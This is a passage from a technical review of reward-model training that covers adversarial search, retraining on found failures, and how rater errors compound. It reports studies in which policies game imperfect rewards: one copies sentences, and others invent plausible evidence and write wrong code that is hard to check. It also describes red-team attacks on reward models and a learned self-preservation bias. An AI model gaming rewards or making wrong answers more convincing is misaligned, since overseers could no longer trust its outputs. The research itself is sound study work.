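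But the raters in this experiment were simulated. A larger reward model scored both answers, and the simulator chose between them at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry model. If the scores differed by one point, it chose the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time. These errors were independent of each other. The same simulator also judged the final policy, so any systematic mistake in its scores would have counted as correct. The experiment shows that selection can work despite random rater errors, but it couldn't show whether selection collects systematic ones.

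Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, used human labels from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. Their method requests labels for pairs whose ranking is still in doubt. Suppose one answer leads the other by an estimated 3 points, give or take 2, and in a second pair the lead is 0.2 points, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but its ranking is already clear, so the method requests a label for the second pair. Reward models trained this way predicted held-out human labels more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods.

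The theory behind the method assumes that raters' choices are noisy but favour the better answer on average. Under that assumption, enough labels will show which answer is better even when the two are nearly tied, although a gap half as large requires about four times as many labels. If most raters prefer the worse answer, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

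Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about which pairs to choose. They collected answers from 30 language models and had an LLM judge label the selected pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pairs improved the reward model about as much as random choice did, and worked worse than random choice for training a policy directly on the pairs. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality did better on both tests. They argue that a judge's preference between two similarly strong answers is noisy, which is close to Gleave and Irving's explanation.

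Choosing pairs with large predicted differences doesn't always help, however. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that selects the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, and then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference. It found no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. All the answers came from the policy in training, so there may have been fewer large differences to find than among answers from 30 models. The labels also came from models rather than people.

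The main change since 2022 is that researchers have found ways to learn raters' preferences from fewer labels. Estimating uncertainty in large reward models remains a key challenge, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026). None of these experiments measured how many of the selected labels were wrong according to a standard independent of the raters or judges who supplied them.

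Choosing clearer pairs would probably reduce the number of rater mistakes, but it might not reduce their share of the disagreements. Suppose the rater and the reward model are each wrong on 5% of clear pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, the rater now makes 50 mistakes instead of 200, which is a large improvement for ordinary training. But the reward model also makes fewer mistakes on these pairs, and because the two error rates are equal, the rater is wrong in half the disagreements, compared with 43% in the first example.

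## Retraining the reward model on the cases found

Once a developer has a set of misjudged answers and a verdict on each, they can retrain the reward model on them. If the verdicts are right, the retrained model should stop rewarding the faults in those answers. Most experiments since 2022 have found that it does. They provide less evidence about whether it also stops rewarding faults that the search never found.

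### People as attackers and labellers

An early experiment used people both to find the failures and to label them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022) had a language model propose the next sentence of a story and trained a classifier to reject any sentence that introduced or worsened an injury. The classifier was not a reward model, because it judged single sentences instead of learning from preference pairs, but the cycle of finding failures, labelling them and retraining was the same. The researchers chose injuries partly because people without special training could recognise them.

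Contractors wrote passages that the classifier would wrongly accept. They could submit a passage only if they believed it described an injury and the classifier gave it an injury score below 0.05. OpenAI's GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful passages. Later, the contractors also had a tool that suggested replacement words, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

Labellers checked every passage and often disagreed with the writers. They marked only 46% of the 1,492 handwritten training examples as injurious, and only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases. If the researchers had assumed that every successful attack was a classifier error, most of the labels in both sets would have been wrong by the labellers' judgment.

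After retraining, the classifier was harder to fool, but contractors could still find failures. The average time they needed to find one rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

On ordinary stories, the benefit of retraining was too small to measure. Without a filter, about 2,400 in 100,000 of the language model's sentences introduced an injury. With the original classifier, about 3 in 100,000 did, and with the retrained one about 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Although the retrained classifier failed on only about 1 in 50,000 ordinary sentences, someone deliberately looking for a failure could still find one in half an hour.

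### Two rounds of Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of Adv-RM's pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then trained a new adversarial policy to attack it, added the pairs this policy found, and trained the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted because the adversarial answers were too alike. If most of the added answers repeat the question, for example, the reward model learns little from thousands more of them except to penalise repetition.

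Ordinary policy training is a better test of the new reward model than another Adv-RM attack. The policy is not trained to make two reward models disagree, so it may expose faults that the adversarial policy did not. Policies trained with the retrained reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

In the simulation, where the gold score was available, retraining raised the policy's best score only slightly. It mainly kept the score from falling later. A developer who knew exactly when to stop ordinary training would therefore have gained little from Adv-RM. In practice, developers don't know this, so having more time before the policy gets worse is useful.

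Part of this benefit may come from training the reward model on clearly bad answers of any kind. RRM, a simpler method, adds pairs in which the worse response answers a different prompt. It also did well, although policy training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

Retraining did not make the reward model noticeably worse at ordinary comparisons. Its accuracy on RewardBench went from 83.3% to 84.0%, rising from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat questions but falling from 97.2% to 96.1% on easier ones. The main drawback was the computing time of 672 GPU-hours, three times as much as for ordinary training.

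### REFORM's smaller additions

REFORM searches the most confidently ranked 5% of the training pairs, and each of these can produce two new pairs. One ranks an underrated good answer above the original bad answer, and the other ranks the original good answer above an overrated bad answer. The new pairs therefore add at most a tenth to the original data. Pathmanathan and Huang then train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

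They tested the reward models on answers that a Llama model had altered in four ways: by padding them, putting harmful words in capitals, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. For each alteration, they measured how much less often the reward model ranked the preferred answer first. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones or ones trained with RRM, which used about seven times as much data. REFORM did slightly worse only on capitals, which is surprising because its search sometimes produced answers with erratic capitals.

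After retraining, the reward model's accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test had 512 pairs, so these are drops of about three and nine pairs. Both could be due to chance, but a test of this size could also miss a real loss of one or two percentage points.

Accuracy in this test means agreement with the original human labels. If REFORM had corrected a mistake that the raters shared, its measured accuracy would have fallen.

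Pathmanathan and Huang also used the new reward model to choose the best of 16 answers and to train policies in two ways. The resulting answers were about as readable as before and equally or slightly less harmful. By some measures, the trained policies gave slightly less varied answers.

### Repairing the policy as well

Correcting a reward model does not change a policy already trained with the old one. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore repair the reward model first, then use it to retrain the policy.

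Their search uses a language model whose tendency to refuse has been removed. The model writes a disguised harmful request by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert asks for a fake video to show to a jury. The model also writes a harmful reply and a safe one. The reward model scores both replies, and the policy writes its own answer to the request.

The most serious cases are those in which the policy complies with a harmful request and the reward model approves, because further training would reinforce the harmful behaviour. In other cases, the reward model favours the harmful reply but the policy refuses the request, or the policy complies but the reward model correctly gives its answer a low score, so further training could correct the policy.

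Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model on all the cases it misjudged. They add general preference data and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so that the reward model doesn't become overcautious. They then use the repaired reward model to train the policy on the requests the policy had handled badly, mixed with the same kinds of additional data.

They applied this to a small Qwen policy and a Skywork reward model. After training on 4,000 cases, the policy gave safe answers to 95% of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, up from 75%. The same two-stage training with 10,800 general safety pairs reached 88%.

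Repairing the reward model seems to have helped a good deal. When Liang and colleagues retrained only the policy on 3,000 cases, keeping the old reward model, the policy reached 86%. When they repaired both models, it reached 91% with only 2,000 cases.

The repaired reward model also improved on an existing test of refusals, from 78.7% to 94.8%. It became slightly worse at recognising good answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, falling from 95.2% to 93.4%. The policy refused 10% of such requests, up from 7%. Without the examples of harmless requests in its training, it would have refused 19%.

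### Success against the same attack

When Liang and colleagues ran their search again on the repaired system, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. But the second search combined the same kinds of topics, personas, goals and tactics as the first, so it could not show how the system would handle a different kind of attack. Liang and colleagues say they did not design ARES to stop attacks that add specially chosen strings of text to a request.

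Many failures also remained. At a rate of 4.3%, the original search's limit of 15,000 attempts would still produce about 645 failures. According to Liang and colleagues, the remaining failures were often ambiguous cases in which people could disagree about whether an answer was harmful. A judge's verdict is also least reliable in such cases.

Adv-RM's attacks ended after two rounds, but for a similar reason this is weak evidence that the reward model has few faults left. It may still have faults that both of Adv-RM's reward models share, which the search cannot find.

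An attack can also fail because its search was too short, which makes the retrained model look safer than it is. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, demonstrated this with a retrieval model, which ranks documents for a search engine. They edited irrelevant documents to try to make the model rank them first. With a short search, this worked 72% of the time on the original model and 9% on the retrained one. With four times as many steps and more candidates at each step, it worked 99.7% of the time on the original model and 78% on the retrained one.

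### Robustness to attacks outside the training

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether training a reward model against one attack protects it from others. Their method needs no new preference labels. It makes a damaged copy $y'$ of an answer $y$ and penalises the reward model if the copy scores higher than the original:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the damage raises the score by 2 points, the penalty is $4w$, where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the damage lowers the score, there is no penalty.

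Some damaged copies of the answers contained random changes to letters and words. Others contained word swaps chosen using the reward model's internal calculations, or an unrelated sentence. The combined training used all three kinds of damage, plus small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model.

The test used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones that the reward models had ranked correctly. An editing attack succeeded if it made a bad answer outscore the good one within 512 steps. An attack that inserted a sentence succeeded if it raised the good answer's score at all. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

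| Training | Random edits | Guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Random edits only | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Guided swaps only | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences only | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against the other but little against inserted sentences. Combined training produced the most robust reward model overall.

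None of the training used natural-sounding swaps, in which a language model suggests words that fit the context, and robustness to them improved only a little. After the combined training, these attacks still succeeded 97% of the time, though the average number of edits rose from 49 to 83, counting each failed attack as 512.

Tamber and colleagues also tried stronger training, which somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 66.9% across two preference tests after ordinary training, 67.8% after combined training at medium strength and 67.1% at high strength. The smaller model's average fell from 63.3% to 62.9% at both strengths.

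The stronger training did not produce better policies either. An LLM judge found no significant difference between policies trained with the medium-strength and high-strength reward models. It slightly preferred both to policies trained with the ordinary reward model. The new policies won about 46% of the comparisons, lost between 39% and 43%, and tied the rest.

Increasing a reward model's size and the amount of ordinary training data does not necessarily make it more robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-V2 reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Random edits succeeded 57% of the time against the model with 3 billion parameters and 84% of the time against the one with 8 billion.

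### Who supplied the labels and judged the results

Ziegler and colleagues paid people for labels throughout their experiment. The later projects mostly used rules and language models.

| Experiment | Labels for the added cases | Judges of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | People | People |
| Bukharin and colleagues | A rule that the ordinary answer is better than the adversarial one | Two LLM judges and a reward model |
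| Pathmanathan and Huang | A rule that a new answer is as good or bad as the one it replaces | Existing human labels for the reward model, an LLM judge for the policies |
| Tamber and colleagues | A rule that a damaged copy should not score higher | Existing test labels for the reward model, an LLM judge for the policies |
| Liang and colleagues | The purpose for which a language model wrote each reply, and an LLM judge for the policy's own answers | Existing test labels for the reward model, the same LLM judge for the policy's safety |

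The rules are reasonable for most of these cases. An answer that only repeats the question is almost certainly worse than an ordinary one, and an unrelated sentence rarely improves an answer. But a rule can fail when an attack makes many changes. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, the original answer explained how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 natural-sounding swaps, the answer scored higher than a refusal, but part of it now warned that racist content was illegal. The edited answer was less harmful than the original, though probably still worse than the refusal. Nobody checked whether each edited answer was still the worse one.

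In ARES, the LLM judge that identified the policy's failures also graded the repaired policy. If the judge didn't recognise some kind of harm, both the search and the final test would miss it. Liang and colleagues asked three security researchers to check 100 of the judge's verdicts. The researchers agreed with all of the "safe" verdicts and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, so the judge was reliable on the kinds of harm that the search produced.

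These experiments mostly retrained reward models on gibberish, damaged text and clearly harmful replies, and none used persuasive answers with factual errors. They show that retraining works when nearly all the labels are correct, but not how well it would work on answers such as "Sydney".

### Mathematics, where a program can supply the labels

In mathematics, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so even subtle errors can be labelled reliably. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses this to train a reward model that grades each step of a solution. A second model, the generator, takes a correct step and tries to change it into a wrong one that the reward model will accept. A program then compares the algebra, numbers and units in the new step with those in the original.

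The checker gains a point for a correct verdict and loses a point for an incorrect one. The generator gains a point if its step is wrong and the checker accepts it, gets nothing if the checker catches the error, and loses a point if its step is still correct. The generator therefore can't gain by producing a correct step that the checker rejects. Half of the checker's training examples are correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the checker can still detect the older errors.

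The errors became subtler during training. One problem uses a die with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double; if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of rolling a 2 on the second roll.

Early in training, the generator simply miscounted the odd numbers. Later, it correctly found that the chance was 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took a plain average and got 1/4. An odd first roll happens only a third of the time, so the right answer is

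$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{2}{9}$$

A hurried rater could easily miss this mistake. The program can still make errors, for example by rejecting a valid step that differs from the reference solution, but fatigue and confident wording don't affect it.

The researchers used the checker to guide four language models in solving problems and compared it with ReST-MCTS, a checker trained on automatically generated solutions without an adversary. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over five problem sets, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A plain average of the scores in its main table gives smaller gains of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench.

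The new checker was slightly worse than ReST-MCTS on problems like those in its training data. Its whole advantage came from the four less familiar sets, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the particular errors it was trained on.

It also worked well as a reward for training a policy. A Gemma model trained with it solved 86.8% of the problems on a standard test, compared with 83.0% for one trained with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% for one rewarded only for correct final answers.

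The checker still missed solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms did not alternate in sign. The labelling program includes a check for unmet conditions, so the labels may not have been the problem. The researchers suspect that the generator had trouble producing this kind of error, which would have left the checker with few examples to learn from.

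## How retraining and optimisation magnify a rater's mistake

Programs can check only some answers, so developers usually have to retrain the reward model on raters' verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. One wrong verdict among thousands does little harm. The harm grows when a search for adversarial examples gathers many wrong verdicts on the same kind of answer, because the reward model then learns a general preference from them and the policy learns to satisfy it.

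### How a search can reverse a preference

Suppose people ask a chatbot about business plans that would lose money. For each plan, raters compare an honest answer, which warns that the plan will fail, with a flattering one, which predicts success. The honest answer is always better, but it is unpleasant to read. Raters choose it in 70 of 100 comparisons and wrongly reject it in the other 30.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If the reward model treats all these pairs alike, training therefore gives the honest answers a lead of

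$$\ln\frac{70}{30} = 0.85$$

The reward model now ranks all 100 pairs correctly, although the raters got 30 of them wrong.

The developer then searches for answers that the reward model scores highly but raters reject. On these pairs the reward model always gives the honest answer the higher score, so the search can return only mistaken rejections of honest answers. If the search finds 60 of these and the developer adds them to the data, raters have rejected the honest answer in 90 of the 160 comparisons. The retrained reward model then gives the flattering answers higher scores.

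| Wrong rejections added | Honest answer chosen | Honest answer rejected | Lead of the honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 60 | 70 | 90 | −0.25 |

The raters' error rate was still 30% during the search, so they judged about 200 new pairs to produce 60 wrong rejections, and they chose the honest answer in the other 140. The search left those 140 out because the rater and the reward model agreed on them. If the developer had added all 200, the totals would have been 210 to 90 and the lead would have stayed at 0.85.

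In effect, the search collects the verdicts of whichever raters are in the minority. This does harm here because the majority is right. It would be useful if most raters preferred flattery, since the minority would then be right.

A second search would undo some of the damage. Since the reward model now scores flattering answers higher, the search would return pairs in which raters reject flattery, as they do 70% of the time. Adding 60 of these correct verdicts would make the totals 130 to 90 in favour of the honest answers, a lead of 0.37. A developer who stopped after the first search would keep a reward model that ranks these pairs wrongly.

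The example leaves out several things. A real reward model reads each answer, so it might learn to score flattery higher only for plans like those in the 60 added cases, or extend the preference to other bad news, such as medical results. Developers often stop training before the scores fit the labels exactly, which would make the change smaller. A real reward model also has faults of its own, so some of the rejections the search returns would be correct.

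The effect of the 60 additions depends on how many of the original pairs concern the same kind of answer. REFORM adds at most a tenth to its original data, but even a much smaller addition can be enough. If only 100 of 60,000 training pairs compare honesty with flattery, the 60 wrong cases enlarge the dataset by 0.1% and still reverse the preference.

### How the policy amplifies a small difference in scores

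Suppose that 5% of the policy's answers about bad business plans are flattering and the rest are honest. If the flattering answers now score highest, best-of-16 picks one whenever at least one appears among the 16 samples. The probability of this is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{16} = 0.56$$

Before the retraining, best-of-16 would have picked a flattering answer only if all 16 samples were flattering, which would practically never happen. After the retraining, the probability of picking a flattering answer is 19% with 4 samples and 96% with 64. Taking more samples normally improves the chosen answer, but here it makes flattery more likely.

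These figures assume that only honesty affects the scores, but in practice clarity, length and other features matter too. If those features give the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, and flattering answers score 0.25 points higher on average, the share of flattering answers would rise only from 5% to about 7%. With a lead of 2 points, it would rise to about 37%. The 56% is therefore an upper limit, which best-of-16 approaches when the reward model's mistaken preference is strong.

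Reinforcement learning can magnify even a small lead. The best possible policy under the drift penalty multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Flattering answers start at 5% of the total. With a lead of 0.25 and $\beta$ at 0.1, their odds are multiplied by about 12 and their share rises to 39%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it rises to 89%.

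This calculation holds even if other features differ, as long as they spread the scores in the same way for honest and flattering answers. Real training usually stops before reaching the best possible policy, so the actual shares would be lower but would move in the same direction.

### Random mistakes and selected ones

The large effect of 60 wrong labels may seem surprising, because reward models tolerate a lot of random error. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this tolerance in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of preference pairs. They used four public datasets and language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

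They concluded that performance was largely unaffected until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. However, with 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and the dataset. If a model's best accuracy is 65%, keeping 78.9% of it leaves 51%, which is hardly better than guessing.

Shen and colleagues explain the tolerance by looking at the reward models' confidence. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. The arithmetic is simple. If raters choose the better answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $f$ of the labels then flips at random, the share of labels that favour the better answer becomes

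$$p(1-f) + (1-p)f$$

With $p$ at 90% and $f$ at 30%, this is 66%. The better answer's lead falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but that answer still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. The order would not change until half of the labels had flipped.

This protection depends on keeping the correct labels in the data, where they outnumber the wrong ones, but a search for disagreements filters out the correct labels. In the business-plan example, the result would have been the same if the raters had no liking for flattery and had merely made random slips. The search discards the 140 correct verdicts and leaves 60 that all err in the same direction, and the reward model can't distinguish those from considered opinions.

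The number of new comparisons this takes depends on how often raters make mistakes. At an error rate of 30%, raters would have to judge about 133 new pairs to produce the 40 wrong rejections that bring the scores level. At 5%, the original totals would be 95 to 5, so levelling the scores would take 90 wrong rejections, which would require about 1,800 new comparisons. That is a lot of work for people, but an LLM judge could do it cheaply.

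Shen and colleagues' experiment also can't show how reward models respond to systematic mistakes. They added random flips to whatever mistakes the datasets already contained. If raters had consistently preferred flattery, a reward model that also preferred flattery would have scored well on test pairs from the same dataset.

### Summaries that exploited the raters' instructions

In their 2019 summarising project, Ziegler and colleagues saw a policy exploit instructions that penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Training on the reward model led the policy to copy whole sentences, though nothing had been built into the system to make it copy. The policy also learned to vary which sentences it copied so as to skip irrelevant introductions.

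Raters significantly preferred these summaries to those of models trained on human-written examples, but did not significantly prefer them to the output of a program that copied the first three sentences of the article. If the aim was a system that could summarise in its own words, the raters' approval made its progress look much greater than it was.

The raters' choices suggested that their standard differed from the researchers'. When two of the researchers picked the best of four summaries, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the hired raters only 46% of the time. Guessing would produce 25% agreement. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a policy with the same group of raters who trained it is "perilous", because it shows only that the policy has learned to please them.

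### More convincing wrong answers

Copying is easy to notice once someone looks for it. Wen and colleagues studied the more serious possibility that training makes a policy's mistakes harder for raters to find. They used two tasks with known right answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

One task was the long-passage one already described, for which several readers without a time limit had established the right answers. Wen and colleagues trained a Llama model on it with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on public comparisons of chatbots.

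In the other task, a DeepSeek model wrote programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. A pilot study had shown that raters usually judged a program by trying two or three simple tests of their own. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as two raters' verdicts matched each other.

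Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs, with 250 examples of each. Raters had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more if they judged correctly. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Approval rose after training in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed.

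The clearest measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
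| Passages, chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters worked at least as hard as before. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds instead of 540, and tried slightly more tests. But the trained model's answers had changed. It invented more plausible evidence about the passages and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

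In one case, the original model's program failed the first test a rater tried, although it passed 58.3% of the full test set. The trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. Training made the program worse and its faults harder for the rater to find.

To check that imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained both models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the examples. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the passages, raters often said they were unsure, because the training had rewarded right answers but not convincing explanations. This control is good evidence that the imperfect rewards, and not reinforcement learning in general, had made the wrong answers more persuasive.

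#### Criticism of the experiment

In a later critique on LessWrong, researchers who had examined the code found that the passage experiments gave the model little chance to learn correct answers. The training program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. When the critics checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 89% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models never saw the passages, so they couldn't check the answers against them. When the model lacked the information it needed, it could therefore raise its score only by sounding right.

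The critics repeated the passage experiment in which the reward model had learned from chatbot comparisons. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from about 50% to more than 70% during training. With these fixes, reinforcement learning taught the model to answer correctly rather than to mislead.

The critics also tried the newer model and the new instructions with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared. This test was narrower than the original because the critics didn't ask people to judge the new answers. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose but correctness didn't, and it is unknown whether the new answers became more convincing.

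The programming experiment had similar but milder faults. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics didn't rerun this experiment, but they would have been somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its result.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. A rater with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and they wanted a reward model with the same weakness. They added that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power, and that they themselves had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. The critics objected that the original paper hadn't mentioned these choices.

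The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary training usually has this effect. It still leaves the more limited conclusion that if a reward can't distinguish right answers from convincing ones, training against it can make wrong answers more convincing to people too. This matters for adversarial examples because retraining a reward model on the verdicts of raters who can't check the facts would produce such a reward.

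### A bias learned from correct verdicts

A reward model can learn a wrong preference even if raters make no mistakes, because a label records which answer is better but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a policy designed to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst to form a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. People surveyed using the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%.

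The labels were mostly right, but the reward model learned the wrong preference from them. Hahm and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers that differed only in that one contained the word "AI", and it scored that answer higher 77% of the time. In a similar test, GPT-4.1, the reward model's own judge, preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The same thing happened, to varying degrees, with nine other biases, including sexism, advertising for Coca-Cola and a desire for self-preservation.

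These results also test the best-of-n formula. In one version of the experiment, the policy linked "AI" to good answers on all prompts, whether or not they contained "can you". The table compares the measured share of chosen answers that mentioned AI with the share the formula predicts if those answers always score highest.

| Number of samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
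| Formula | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | 100% |

The formula works fairly well here because the word was strongly linked to quality. In another version, answers with the word were only slightly better than the rest, and their measured share rose from 11% to 33% over 16 samples, while the formula predicts about 85%. When there was no difference in quality, their share didn't rise.

Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs that favoured "AI" into ordinary preference data, and 5% of these pairs had about as much effect on best-of-n as the original dataset. This supports the idea that a few labels can create a strong preference if they all favour the same thing.

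The effect was weaker on policies that had not learned to link "AI" with quality. When the researchers trained two such policies with a biased reward model, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Much of the increase in the main experiment therefore depended on its unusual policy, which the researchers had created on purpose. They leave open whether ordinary training would produce a similar policy.

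A search for adversarial examples could expose this kind of fault. If it produced pairs of answers that differed only in the word "AI", GPT-4.1's verdicts would mostly be right, and retraining on them should reduce the bias. But a better reward model would not be enough to keep best-of-n from favouring answers with the word in this experiment, because those answers were better in other ways. Hahm and colleagues found the same preference when they used four independent reward models that scored the word slightly lower.

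### Whether more feedback corrects the mistake

If a policy exploits a fault in the reward model, raters will eventually see the results, but researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research organisation FAR AI, argues that the models developers use to train or check other models will usually have exploitable faults. It rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because the training gives the policy a direct incentive to find such faults.

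In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that developers can keep collecting human verdicts on the policy's latest answers. When the policy exploits a fault in the reward model, raters mark those answers down and the reward model learns to do the same. The reward model will still have faults elsewhere, but it only needs to be accurate for the sort of answers the policy currently gives. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that developers need more labels, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

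Greenblatt added the important condition that the policy must not be able to fool the raters themselves. He regarded fooling the raters as a different problem from the one in the post.

Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, accepted much of this argument for ordinary chatbots but doubted that developers could afford enough labels. If the reward model generalised from each correction, the number of labels needed might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task. If raters had to correct almost every fault separately, the number might grow exponentially. He expected the problem to be worst when developers wanted a model to outperform people at a task, since this would take much more training than adjusting an ability the model already had.

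They also disagreed about the harm done in the meantime. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily might teach a model habits that later training would hide rather than remove. He suggested returning the policy to an earlier version after each correction, so that it would lose what it had learned from the faulty reward. Greenblatt thought a policy that exploited a reward model would mostly just be less useful.

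Some of the evidence supports Greenblatt. While training their summarising policy, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting verdicts on its new summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times. Raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained without new verdicts, which often wrote inaccurate summaries. The raters had been told to look for inaccuracy, and their continued feedback helped to correct it. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving in labels also suggests that collecting this feedback is becoming less expensive, although their raters were simulated.

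But the same 19 rounds of retraining didn't stop the policy from copying, which nobody had asked the raters to penalise.

Hahm and colleagues tested how repeated feedback affected the bias towards the word "AI". After each round of training, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers retrained the reward model on the old and new pairs together, then trained the original policy again. The bias still grew rapidly in the first three rounds. It grew more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but by then the answers were also improving less.

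The delay occurred because the policy soon mentioned AI in nearly every answer, so both answers in most new pairs contained the word. The reward model couldn't learn from comparing them that the word was unnecessary, and the new pairs only diluted the old ones. Pairs in which only one answer contained the word would have been more informative, but the policy had almost stopped producing them.

By the fifth round, the experiment's dataset contained about 15,360 pairs. At $3 per pair, which is what Bharadwaj and colleagues paid for three judgments, human labels would have cost about $46,000. A large company could easily afford that, which counts against the strongest version of Gleave's worry. But all that labelling went into suppressing a single word, and the quality of the answers suffered.

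The passage experiments show what can happen when Greenblatt's condition fails. Raters chose between two answers, so their verdicts can be turned into scores as in the business-plan example. Before training on chatbot comparisons, raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers. A reward model fitted to those verdicts would give the right answers a small lead of 0.13. After training, raters accepted 70.2% of them, which would give the wrong answers a lead of 0.86.

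Given the critique of the experiment, these exact figures are an unreliable guide to ordinary training, and their direction matters more. Greenblatt's argument relies on collecting verdicts on the policy's latest answers, which may be the ones raters find hardest to judge. Gleave noted that human feedback can't correct anything once a task is too complex for people to assess.

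## Detecting wrong labels from the data

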